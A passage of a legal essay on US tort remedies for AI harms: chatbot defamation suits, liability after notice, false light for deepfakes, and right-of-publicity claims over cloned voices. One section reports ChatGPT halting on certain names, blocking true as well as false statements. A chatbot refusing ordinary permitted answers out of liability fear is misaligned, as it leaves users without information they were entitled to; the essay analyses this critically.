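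Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, uses the same word, "sensational", for this way of proving malice, and Volokh regards the chatbot's admissions as red herrings. Their doubts are well founded. An admission is good evidence when the person making it knows what he did and loses something by admitting it. A language model has no reputation to protect and, unless its makers have given it their files, no access to the server logs or to evidence of the engineers' motives. It generates confessions by the same process as accusations, and leading questions can often produce either. If Google did rig its model against Starbuck, emails and design documents should show it, and the judge's order lets him ask for those.

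### Liability after notice

In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh restates his view that a company could be liable even under the malice standard, which requires knowing or reckless falsehood. This could happen if the company learns that its software regularly produces a specific false statement about someone and does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. The company would then be like a newspaper that reprints a story after reading a letter correcting it. Volokh would also let private people sue for negligent design, but only for damages they can prove.

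Starbuck warned Google repeatedly. On 13 December 2023 he posted on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, to complain that Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, had tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him the same day. He complained publicly again on 22 February 2024, and two days later the employee told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the suit came after those letters, the first five within two days of the second letter.

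Repeated warnings are not quite the same as notice of a specific falsehood, however. The 2023 complaint concerned a white supremacist, and the suit concerns sexual assaults, a shooting and a riot. Someone who knows that a model has generated one false statement about a man has reason to expect others, but cannot know that a particular statement is false before the model generates it. The letters could show notice of the specific statements, but Starbuck did not attach them to his complaint, so Adams did not know what they identified. She held only that they might have listed the same statements and reached the people who could fix them.

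The strongest item on Starbuck's list is the riot, which appeared in answers from Google's AI on four separate days in August 2025. If the letter of 31 July mentioned it, Google had two weeks' warning before the first of those answers and nearly four before the last. The sexual allegations varied between answers: one described eight accusers, another a fictitious ex-wife, and a third a youth group. Under Volokh's test, his case will probably depend on whether "reasonable steps" include blocking accusations that nobody has yet seen. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, Google says that most of the claims relate to Bard hallucinations that it addressed in 2023, and that a creative user can prompt any chatbot into misleading statements.

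Keene's case fits the proposal better. He says that he complained twice in May 2025 about the life sentence, and that Google apologised privately for an "unknown error". According to the complaint he amended in October 2026, on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview was still falsely describing him as serving a life sentence. His newer complaints are weaker because he did go to prison, and a jury might see little difference between "drug dealer" and "former drug-dealing kingpin", the phrase in a September 2026 overview.

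The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, published a proposal that goes further by making notice a condition of every claim. A model's operator would lose Section 230 protection only if the victim met a list of requirements, including concrete harm and the operator's unreasonable inaction after notice. That would give companies more certainty, but it would leave a private person with no remedy for business lost before he found out what the chatbot was generating, which may be most of his losses. Volokh's version handles those early losses better because it keeps the negligence claim.

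### Has anyone won damages?

Apparently no American court has awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot. Feiner reported this in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, while Google's motion in the Starbuck case was pending, and no award has come to light since. Both *Starbuck* and *Keene* have only survived early attempts to end them. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, whose chatbot had also placed him at the Capitol riot, settled in August 2025.

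The claim in *Walters* also failed on damages, because Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. Starbuck pleads emotional distress, including fear that someone who believes the accusations will attack him. Adams accepted that as enough for now, even under Tennessee law, which does not presume damages.

A commercial plaintiff may have an easier time. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued after Google's AI Overviews showed searchers a claim that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The company says that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* records that Google moved the case to federal court and that Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. In the latest reported step, a federal judge ruled that the case belongs in Minnesota state court because Google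 missed a key deadline.

### The contractor's case

The contractor in case A is in much the same position as Wolf River. "A former client sued him for fraud" is a precise claim that anyone can check against court records. It is false, and it injures him in his trade. Unlike Riehl, his customers had no inside knowledge and no reason to suspect that particular answer. The AI company will point to its disclaimer, and the contractor should answer that it gave his customers no information about him.

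He first needs a customer who will testify that she read the answer and hired someone else. His own searches don't prove publication, and if he asks his brother to run the same query, the company will argue that he arranged the publication himself. One such customer would probably help his case more than 2.8 million anonymous users will help Starbuck's, because her testimony would prove both publication and damage. If he gets past the pleading stage, he can also ask for the company's logs.

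He is better off on fault than Walters or Keene because he is a private person and need only prove negligence in most states, but he must bring the expert evidence that Walters lacked. He should also write to the company at once, enclosing the question, the answer, the date and proof that no such lawsuit exists. If the same answer appears afterwards, he can argue actual malice, which would make punitive damages possible.

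On the five questions for whether a tort suffices, the contractor's position is mixed but fairly good. The elements fit, he can identify the company, it can pay, and every state recognises defamation. Relief will be slow, though. The Munich publishers got an order less than four months after Google's AI repeated the false claims despite a formal warning, but Volokh expects a temporary injunction to be harder to get in the United States, though not necessarily impossible. A new statute on chatbot defamation could give the contractor a faster correction procedure, but he does not need one to establish that he has been wronged.

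### The names ChatGPT would not write

Fear of lawsuits may already have changed what chatbots will discuss. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names, most famously David Mayer, but also Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, but did not explain the others in detail. At least two of the men had obvious grounds for complaint. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual-harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented against him.

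If the threat of a lawsuit was the reason for the block, ordinary tort law had a chilling effect without any statute or court order. The block stopped the false statement about Hood, but also every true one, including that he was a whistleblower. It also affected anyone else who shared one of the blocked names. A company loses little by refusing to answer a question about a person, since refusing may annoy the user but answering risks a lawsuit.

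Liability after notice makes this worse in one respect. A company that receives a letter like Starbuck's can try to train its model to avoid each new falsehood, or it can block the sender's name and be certain of avoiding them all. A man with a real fraud conviction can send the same letter, and an employee who has only a few minutes to check it may not find out whether the complaint is valid. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that allowing claims against AI companies will bring many more of them, both sound and unsound.

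His requirement of a specific false statement limits the damage somewhat, because a complainant who has to identify the sentence and say why it is false gives the company something narrower to block than his name. Courts could help by treating a targeted filter, or a rule that the model must find a source before it mentions a crime, as a reasonable step even if an occasional error gets through. If courts accept only perfect suppression, companies will block names. That would hurt the contractor too, because a homeowner who asked the chatbot for builders in his town would never see him on the list.

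## False light when a fake offends without ruining a reputation

The scholar William Prosser identified false light in 1960 as one of four ways to invade a person's privacy. The other three are intruding on her seclusion, publicising private facts about her, and appropriating her name or likeness.

The standard definition of false light is in section 652E of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), the American Law Institute's (ALI) influential summary of judge-made law. The defendant must have given publicity to something that places the plaintiff "before the public in a false light". The false light must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have known that the material was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The plaintiff need not show that anyone thinks less of her. Under the commentary to section 652E, excerpted in the Supreme Court of Florida's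 *Jews For Jesus, Inc. v. Edith Rapp* (2008), it is enough that the publicity attributes to her characteristics, conduct or beliefs that are not hers.

The fault requirement also has a constitutional source, *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). Three escaped convicts had held James Hill and his family hostage in their home and released them unharmed. A Broadway play later told a similar story with added violence, and *Life* magazine presented it as a re-enactment of the Hills' ordeal. The article did not make the family look bad, but it was untrue, and Hill won damages under New York's privacy statute. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the jury had not been required to find that the magazine knew the article was false or was reckless about whether it was. Schwartz (1991), in *Explaining and Justifying a Limited Tort of False Light Invasion of Privacy*, discusses whether the negligence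 standard that *Gertz* allows for private plaintiffs in defamation should also apply to false light.

| | Defamation | False light |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Loss of reputation | A false public portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive |
| Audience | One person other than the subject | The public, or a large number of people |
| Fault | Negligence in most states if the plaintiff is a private person, actual malice if she is a public figure | Knowledge or recklessness, whoever the plaintiff is |
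| Remedy | Money for lost reputation, distress and lost income | Money, mainly for distress, but also for lost reputation or business |

For a private person, false light is harder to prove than defamation in two respects. Wells-Edwards's *What's in a Voice?* nevertheless recommends that victims of voice cloning sue for false light where their state allows it, and ranks defamation a close second. That advice may suit a celebrity, who has to prove actual malice for either claim, but it wouldn't help the school principal sue the parent who forwarded the recording, because the parent was careless at most.

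### The woman at the rally

Suppose a retired bus driver who has never attended a political event finds a realistic picture online of herself weeping with joy at a candidate's rally. One of the candidate's admirers generated it using a photo of her from a neighbourhood website and posted it, and 400,000 people have seen it. She cannot stand the candidate, but strangers now congratulate her in the supermarket.

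She would struggle to prove defamation, because plenty of respectable people go to rallies and some of them cry. She could more easily prove most of a false light claim, because the audience is large, she was not there, and the man who made the picture knew it. The dispute would be over whether the picture is highly offensive. At an earlier stage of *Rapp*, a Florida appeals court reasoned that the tort covers major misrepresentations of someone's character, history, activities or beliefs, and gave a false party affiliation as a possible example. A jury might still regard one face in a crowd as trivial, but the tears help her because they imply devotion as well as attendance.

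A rather similar claim succeeded in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974). A reporter for a Cleveland newspaper visited the family of a man who had died in a bridge collapse. The widow was out, but he described her expression as if he had met her. A jury found for her on a false light theory, and the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the verdict against the reporter and the newspaper's publisher.

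False light can cover other fakes that leave a reputation intact. The Restatement's illustrations include a film that invents a romance for a real war hero. Judges have also suggested that a false report of someone's terminal illness could qualify, and a cloned voice message in which a teacher tells parents she is dying would be a modern version. The fake pledge to a children's hospital, which gave the principal no defamation claim, probably would not qualify either. It might embarrass her, but few people would find a false reputation for generosity highly offensive.

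### Why some states reject the tort

If the bus driver lived in Texas, she could not sue for false light. The leading case is the Texas Supreme Court's *Cain v. Hearst Corp* (1994). Clyde Cain, who was serving a life sentence for murder, sued over a *Houston Chronicle* article that called him a burglar, thief, pimp and killer. He objected only to the statements that he belonged to the "Dixie Mafia" and might have killed as many as eight people. He sued for false light because he had waited a year and a half, and the limit for libel was one year.

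Five of the nine justices refused to recognise the tort because it largely duplicates defamation. Where it goes further, they said, it lacks the protections that defamation law gives speakers, such as privileges for reporting on government proceedings and reduced damages after a correction. An editor can look out for facts that would damage someone's reputation, but the justices worried that under false light any detail in a story, however innocuous, might lead to a lawsuit.

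The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1998), and the Supreme Court of Florida reached the same result ten years later. A Florida jury had recently awarded a businessman $18.28 million over a newspaper's truthful coverage of his wife's death, but an appeals court overturned the award because he had sued after the time limit for defamation. Prosser himself had wondered whether false light might swallow up defamation law. In *A Ray of Hope to Eliminate False Light*, Kosseff describes privacy law as giving plaintiffs an "end-run around the First Amendment".

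The Florida justices added that they could find no case in which an appeals court had upheld a judgment based solely on false light, and they cited a scholar who had reviewed about 600 cases with a similar result. *Cantrell*, which their opinion mentions, appears to be an exception. Still, a tort that has so rarely succeeded on its own in half a century has had little practical effect. That record may be a poor guide to the future, however, because until recently, putting a private person in an invented scene took a film crew, or at least a dishonest reporter.

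The four dissenters in Texas observed that the two objections are in tension, because if false light covers only what defamation already covers, recognising it can hardly chill much additional speech. The majority's position is coherent only if false light reaches slightly further than defamation and the limits of that extra reach are unclear, which is roughly what the majority concluded.

Courts can answer the complaint about missing protections by applying defamation's limits to false light, and many do. Tennessee applies the privileges. The Supreme Court of New Jersey applied defamation's one-year time limit in *Chipola v. Flannery* (2025) and noted that most jurisdictions do the same. The Texas majority thought a separate tort with these limits would serve no useful purpose. That is true for Cain, whose complaint was about his reputation, but the bus driver would still gain a claim that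 defamation does not give her.

The vagueness of "highly offensive" is a more serious problem, because the standard depends on a jury's taste. In an example very close to the bus driver's case, the Texas majority wrote that if people could sue over a false association with a cause, newspapers would have to stop photographing protests, since someone in the crowd might not support it. This overlooks the fault requirement. A photographer who takes a genuine picture of a crowd does not know that one man in it disagrees with the speaker, and has no particular reason to suspect it. The person who generated the rally picture knew that the bus driver was never there. False light is therefore much less dangerous to journalism when it concerns fabricated scenes than when it concerns the selection and arrangement of true facts, which was the complaint behind the $18.28 million award.

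Florida's decision also made defamation easier to claim for people like the bus driver. Edith Rapp, who was Jewish, had sued because a Jews for Jesus newsletter falsely reported that she had accepted its beliefs. The lower court rejected her defamation claim because the ordinary reader would not think less of her. The Supreme Court of Florida rejected her false light claim, but it adopted the defamation rule that George relies on, under which it is enough that a "substantial and respectable minority" would think less of the person. When the case returned to the lower court, the Florida District Courts of Appeal's *Rapp v. Jews for Jesus, Inc* (2009) found that Rapp had stated a defamation claim.

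The bus driver could try the same argument in Florida if, say, most of her old union colleagues regard the candidate as an enemy of working people. She would then be better off than with false light, because she would need to prove only negligence. Justice Wells, who dissented on this point, objected that nobody can know how many people make a minority substantial, or what makes it respectable. His criticism is fair, and it means that Florida avoided one vague standard partly by relying on another.

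### Is false light closer to privacy than to defamation?

By 2008 a majority of states had recognised false light, according to the Florida opinion. Ohio's highest court declined to adopt the tort in 1983 but accepted it in *Welling v. Weinfeld* (2007), reasoning that defamation protects a person's standing in the outside world while privacy protects her inner self. The ALI is now rewriting its summary. The draft its members approved in 2026, listed on the page for the ALI's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, covers defamation, including defamation by implication, but not yet false light.

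Goldberg and Zipursky's *A Tort for the Digital Age* (2024) is the most developed recent defence of false light. They argue that the tort most like it is publicising private facts, not the one critics have compared it with. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977) limits the private facts tort to matters that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and are not of legitimate concern to the public. Goldberg and Zipursky would likewise confine false light to subjects that are private and not newsworthy. Their central idea, taken from the earlier scholar Melville Nimmer, is that someone who can sue over a humiliating true depiction of her private life should also be able to sue over a humiliating false one.

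In *Lake*, two young women left holiday film at a Wal-Mart photo lab, and a picture of them naked in the shower was soon circulating in their town. They blamed Wal-Mart's staff. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed them to sue for publication of private facts, because people normally choose who sees them naked. Had someone generated the same picture with AI, that claim would have been doubtful, since courts generally understand the tort to cover true disclosures. The obvious alternative would have been false light, the one privacy tort the court rejected. It is hard to see why a woman should have a weaker claim because the naked picture of her is fake.

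This version of the tort also answers much of the free-speech objection, since a newspaper covering public affairs would face little risk from a claim limited to private matters of no news value. But the bus driver would probably lose. A political rally is a public event, and who turns out for a candidate is news. She could reply that her feelings about politics are private until she chooses to share them, but the picture shows her apparently sharing them with a crowd. Goldberg and Zipursky's limits fit the invented romance, the fake illness and the fake nude much better than invented political beliefs.

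### The group chat and the label

Even in a state that accepts false light, the student in case C has two problems. Her classmate sent the fake nude to a group chat, and false light requires wide publicity. The Minnesota Supreme Court describes this as publicity "to a large number of people", and according to the Digital Media Law Project's *False Light* a single reader is not enough. A chat with twelve members probably falls short, although those twelve may be the people whose opinion matters most to her. (A chatbot's answer to a single customer falls short too, so the contractor gains nothing from this tort.)

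If a court treated the chat as public because any member can forward the picture in seconds, the publicity requirement would exclude very little, since the same is true of almost every message. A more modest approach is to wait to see whether the picture spreads and hold liable whoever posts it widely knowing that it is fake, but that would help the student only after the damage had grown.

The label is the bigger problem, as it is in defamation, because a picture that every viewer knows to be fake hardly places her in a false light. The classmate who added the label can also argue that he took care not to mislead anyone. Both difficulties largely disappear if someone crops the label off and posts the picture on a public site.

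If Texas, Florida and Minnesota all began to recognize false light, some victims would benefit, mainly those depicted in fakes that look authentic and reach a large audience. A labelled picture in a small chat would remain outside the tort. That is a little odd on Goldberg and Zipursky's reasoning, because the humiliation they want to redress does not depend on whether viewers are deceived. But section 652E refers to the "falsity of the publicized matter", so a court that wanted to cover labelled fakes would have to change an element of the tort.

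The English privacy tort, misuse of private information, depends on whether the information is private rather than whether it is true, which is partly why Keren-Paz prefers it to defamation for sexual fakes. He argues, mostly as a proposal for what the law should become, that liability should extend even to fakes that viewers know are fake. Moosavian (2026), in *Saving 'Souls'?*, likewise thinks that English judges could develop the tort step by step to cover intrusive deepfakes. An American court could in principle do the same with the tort of publicising private facts. It would first have to abandon the usual assumption that the facts must be true, and the student would still have to show that twelve classmates count as the public.

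## Appropriation and the right of publicity for cloned faces and voices

Defamation and false light both require a falsehood, so the "AI" label on the student's picture badly weakens her claims. Appropriation, another of Prosser's four privacy torts, requires only a use without consent. Section 652C of the Restatement makes a person liable if he "appropriates to his own use or benefit the name or likeness of another". An advertiser who clones an actor's face for a commercial without her permission is still appropriating her likeness, even if he tells viewers the truth by printing "AI-generated" across the bottom.

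Around 1900, a flour company put a portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on some 25,000 posters without her consent. New York's highest court ruled 4–3 in 1902 that she had no claim. The next year, the state legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and legislators later added voices. That statute, now Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, is the basis for the fullest ruling so far on voice clones.

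### Privacy and publicity

The right of publicity grew out of the privacy tort in 1953, when two chewing-gum companies went to court over photographs of the same baseball players. The federal appeals court in New York held that a player could sell the exclusive right to use his picture, which he could not do with a claim for hurt feelings, and that the buyer could enforce that right against a competitor.

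Appropriation protects a person's dignity, while the right of publicity protects the market value of a person's identity. If a retired bus driver found her face on a leaflet for funeral insurance, she would have lost no fee, because nobody was going to hire her, but she could reasonably feel used. A film star who appears in advertisements every month would not feel humiliated by one more, but she would want to be paid for it.

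Publicity statutes usually require use in advertising or on goods. Under the commentary to section 652C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, appropriation does not require a commercial benefit, although some states have limited their own version to commercial uses. A claim for wounded dignity normally ends when the person dies, though the Restatement makes an exception for appropriation. The right of publicity is more like property and passes to heirs in many states, lasting 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York.

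Judges often use "appropriation" and "right of publicity" as names for the same claim. California's common-law version requires that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity to his advantage, "commercially or otherwise", without her consent and to her injury. The Restatement's commentary adds that the defendant must have taken advantage of the reputation, prestige or some other value of the plaintiff's name or likeness, a limit that matters a good deal for people who are not famous. For example, a novelist who happens to give his villain the same name as a real dentist has not appropriated the dentist's name.

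### Singers hired to sound like someone else

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler's agent whether she would sing in a commercial, and he refused. The agency had a licence for the song. It hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler's work thought they were hearing her.

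Midler had no copyright claim, because the agency had licensed the song and nobody had copied her recording. California's publicity statute didn't apply either, because it covers the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial belonged to Hedwig, her imitator. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied instead on California's judge-made law. It held that a seller commits a tort by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

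Tom Waits had a stronger case because he had said publicly that musicians should not make commercials. Frito-Lay's advertising agency hired a singer who had spent years performing Waits's songs to imitate him in a radio advertisement for corn chips. The agency's staff knew the legal risk and recorded a second version without the imitation, but Frito-Lay chose the first. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Waits would never have accepted a fee for the advertisement, and more than half of the compensation was for his distress, mainly at being made to look like a hypocrite. Even the commercial version of this claim therefore protects dignity to some extent.

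Both rulings apply easily to AI imitations of a famous singer. Under their reading of the California statute, however, other people's protection may depend on how the synthetic voice was made. A clone built from an actor's recordings is arguably her own voice, processed by a machine, so it may fall under the statute, which does not require fame. A synthetic voice that engineers adjusted by ear until it sounded like her is more like Hedwig's performance, and may fall only under the rule in *Midler*, which does require fame, even though listeners cannot tell the two voices apart.

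### Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, strangers on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200 to read scripts. When the actors asked what the recordings were for, the buyers promised Sage that nobody outside their company would hear them and told Lehrman that they were for research only. According to the actors' complaint, the buyers worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software. Some years later, the two actors listened to a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

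In July 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025). At that stage, he had to assume that the actors' allegations were true.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, Sections 50 and 51 | Survived | Lovo used recognisable voices in trade without written consent |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The buyers agreed in writing to limit the use |
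| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it allegedly did not have |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo used the recording itself in its marketing |
| Copyright, for training the software | Failed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain how the training infringed |
| Copyright, for the cloned speech | Failed | Copyright protects a recording and does not protect a voice |
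| Lanham Act (federal trademark law) | Failed | The voices were the product and did not work as a brand |
| Fraud | Failed | The broken promise belonged in the contract claim, and the actors showed no out-of-pocket loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Failed | New York's statute displaces such claims |

Lovo's main defence to the Civil Rights Law claim was that the legislature had added a section on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, so it must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already held, in Lindsay Lohan's suit over a video game, that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait", so legislators had no need to mention living people again. He thought "voice" was, if anything, a broader word than "picture", because it does not refer to any particular medium. Giving the clones invented stage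 names did not protect Lovo either, since what matters is whether people recognise the voice. Lehrman and Sage had statements from colleagues who recognised their voices, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from the real speaker.

The judge's ruling on timing may prove just as useful to victims. New York allows only one year to sue, counted from the first publication, and Lovo had been using the voices for longer than that. But Lovo's software produced new speech in the actors' voices whenever a customer typed a sentence, so Oetken was willing to treat later clips as new publications, unlike reprints of a single photograph.

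The case was easier than many others will be. Lovo had hired Lehrman and Sage, so they had contracts, whereas an actor whose voice someone copied from a film trailer would have none. Lovo also raised no free-speech defence, so the ruling helps little in deciding whether a documentary maker may clone a dead politician's voice to read his letters, or whether a comedian may clone a living politician's voice.

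The actors have since rewritten their claim about training. In an autumn 2025 brief, Lovo (2025) called their explanation "word salad" and asked Oetken to dismiss the claim again. He does not appear to have published a ruling on that request, and no jury has heard the surviving claims.

### False endorsement

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act prohibits commercial uses of a name, symbol or device that are likely to confuse people about who sponsors or approves a product. Celebrities use it against advertisements that imply their endorsement. Woody Allen won such a case in 1985 over a lookalike in a video-rental advertisement. The jury in *Waits* accepted a similar claim, although the Ninth Circuit struck out the separate damages for it because they duplicated his other damages.

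This claim has an advantage over state law because it is the same in all fifty states. But unlike appropriation, it depends on confusion, so an advertiser who prominently announces that the voice is synthetic and that the real person has nothing to do with the product may well have a defence.

Lovo argued that a voice can never qualify and that Lehrman and Sage were not celebrities anyway. Oetken rejected both arguments because a voice can identify a person as well as a face can, and the law requires only enough recognition for consumers to be confused. The claim still failed because the voices did not suggest an endorsement. Oetken compared them with pictures of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, over which Ruth's daughters had sued and lost. The pictures showed buyers what was in the calendar and did not suggest that Ruth had approved it. Similarly, Lovo's customers bought Kyle Snow's voice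 because they wanted a narrator.

He also worried about real people who happen to sound alike. The Lanham Act does not require intent, so on the actors' theory Lehrman could sue a newcomer to the profession who was born with a similar voice. And because people can sell trademark rights, an actor might lose control of her own identity. Oetken cited a case in which Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to the Cousteau Society, which sued to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

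These are good reasons for caution about human doubles, but they apply less well to software that a company built from a particular man's recordings. A rule limited to deliberate copying would have avoided most of these problems. New York's statute already covered such copying, however, so the judge had little reason to stretch federal law.

### David Greene and other pending suits

Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. David Greene, a former host on National Public Radio (NPR), the American public broadcaster, believes that the male host imitates him. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he accuses the company of "deliberate acts of theft". He relies on California's publicity statute, its judge-made right of publicity, unfair competition law and unjust enrichment. Google's spokesman says that the voice is based on a paid professional actor,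 according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

Google moved the case to federal court and argued that it was about copying Greene's radio recordings, which would mean that the federal Copyright Act displaced his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to the California courts on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Vondran Legal. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that Greene was complaining about the output, a voice that sounds like his, and not about the recordings Google may have used as input. Copyright does not cover a voice as such. Google also argued that *Midler* applies only to human imitators, but Breyer found that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

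The principle that defeated Lehrman and Sage's copyright claim over the cloned speech thus preserved Greene's claims under state law. But Breyer decided only which court should hear the case, and he started from a strong presumption in favour of the state court. Google filed a demurrer, arguing that the complaint would not amount to a valid claim even if every fact in it were true. A California judge overruled it in October 2026, as Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

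Greene still has to prove what happened inside Google, and his published evidence is thin. His complaint cites a forensic analysis that gave only 53 to 60 per cent confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings. Under *Midler* he can win without showing that Google used his recordings, but he must show deliberate imitation. An email asking for "someone like David Greene" would be stronger evidence of that than any forensic score. If Google hired an actor who naturally talks like a public-radio host, Greene should lose, even if many of his friends hear him in the result.

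Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems. Both companies asked judges in the summer of 2026 to dismiss the cases (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). Narrators who complain only about training will probably find the copyright objection harder to answer than Greene did, because they say the companies took recordings.

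Courts abroad are also extending publicity rights to voices. Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese anime actor known for his baritone, sued TikTok over an account that had used an AI version of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court accepted that exploiting the commercial appeal of someone's voice can infringe publicity rights. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that this was the first such ruling in Japan. Tsuda still lost because the account had closed before judgment, leaving nothing to delete.

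### The actor's case

The actor in case B would do best in New York. The advertiser used her voice in an advertisement without written consent, which satisfies every element of the claim if the commercial ran in the state. She need not be famous, but she must prove that the voice is recognisably hers. A few directors and colleagues who know her work could testify to that, as Lehrman's did. The advertiser may say it bought the voice in good faith from a company that promised full commercial rights. But Oetken pointed out that Lovo's customers could be liable too, and under the New York statute a defendant's knowledge matters mainly to punitive damages.

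The outcome is less certain in California. She cannot use *Midler* because few people have heard of her, so she needs the statute. The advertiser will argue that a clone is an imitation and not her "voice", but that argument seems weak if the software learned from her recordings. A court could treat the clone as her voice passed through a machine, as in a telephone call.

Elsewhere she may face the Restatement's limit on value. The advertiser could say that it wanted a warm, trustworthy female voice and had never heard of her, so it made no use of her reputation. She should answer that the value lies in the quality of her voice, which clients pay her for. That answer is persuasive, but some judges will compare her case to those of the novelist and the dentist. Her Lanham Act claim is weak everywhere, because listeners who don't know who she is won't think she endorses car insurance.

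A voice actor whose voice is cloned for an advertisement can find the advertiser, it can pay damages, and a court can order it to stop. The main difficulty is that her claim is small. Voice-over work earns hundreds to thousands of dollars a project, which would not cover a lawyer for long. California awards legal fees to whichever side wins, which helps an actor with a strong case and deters one with a doubtful case. The voice actors Lehrman and Sage have asked to represent every actor whom Lovo cloned, and a class action may be the only practical route for small claims like theirs.

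### Does the Grammarly suit show a gap?

In 2025 the writing tool Grammarly introduced a feature called Expert Review. Paying users could submit a text and receive AI-generated comments "inspired" by named experts, including Stephen King, Steven Pinker and some who had died. Nobody appears to have asked the experts, and the company withdrew the feature after a backlash, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist whose name the feature used, sued Grammarly's owner in March 2026. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), concerns the names and identities of hundreds of writers and editors.

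In a *New York Times* essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin wrote that she would normally call for new laws, but that in her case an old one is "able to do the job". She counted at least 25 states with publicity statutes like New York's. For other people, she worries that too few states recognise the right and that existing rules are badly suited to software that can imitate anybody, according to the law professor Jennifer Rothman's summary of the essay. She therefore supports the proposed NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas.

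Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same lawsuit. She argues that virtually every state protects people through statutes or court decisions, so counting only statutes understates the protection. A handful of states have not addressed the question, but none has rejected the right. Most of these laws cover ordinary people as well as celebrities. Angwin also left out claims she could have made, including false endorsement. Rothman wants a high bar for new legislation because a bad federal law could displace better state ones. She adds that the NO FAKES Act might not cover Angwin, since it concerns voices and visual likenesses and Grammarly used names.

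Rothman's account of how many states recognise the right is more convincing, and it largely explains why Peng and Lee found states without one. A list of such states can include both those that refuse to recognise the right and those whose courts have never had to decide. She is also right about ordinary people. Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California found plausible a former schoolteacher's claims that the genealogy company Ancestry.com used teachers' and students' likenesses to sell subscriptions. But a state can recognise the right and still leave doubt about whether it covers an unfamiliar voice, which is the actor's problem.

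Rothman's suggestion about false endorsement is sound for Angwin, even though the same kind of claim failed in *Lehrman*. Kyle Snow's listeners in that case were buying a sound, but Grammarly's customers could have got anonymous advice from any chatbot, so the experts' names served as an endorsement. A clear notice that the experts had taken no part would weaken the claim. Unjust enrichment, which Angwin did bring according to Top Class Actions (2026), looks shakier because Oetken held that New York's statute displaces it.

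Grammarly's tool was a commercial product that used real names to attract subscribers, which is close to what happened to Abigail Roberson. A suit like that cannot resolve whether older law is adequate for fakes that nobody sells, or for companies that sell only the tools for making them.

**Noncommercial fakes.** New York's statute gives the student in case C no claim, because a group chat is neither advertising nor trade. In a state that follows the Restatement's commentary, she has a respectable argument that her classmate used her likeness for his own purposes, to amuse his friends or to humiliate her. The "AI" label doesn't matter, and neither does the number of people in the chat, since appropriation has no publicity requirement. But most decided cases involve money, and a judge might doubt that cruelty counts as a "benefit" or that the classmate exploited any value in her likeness.

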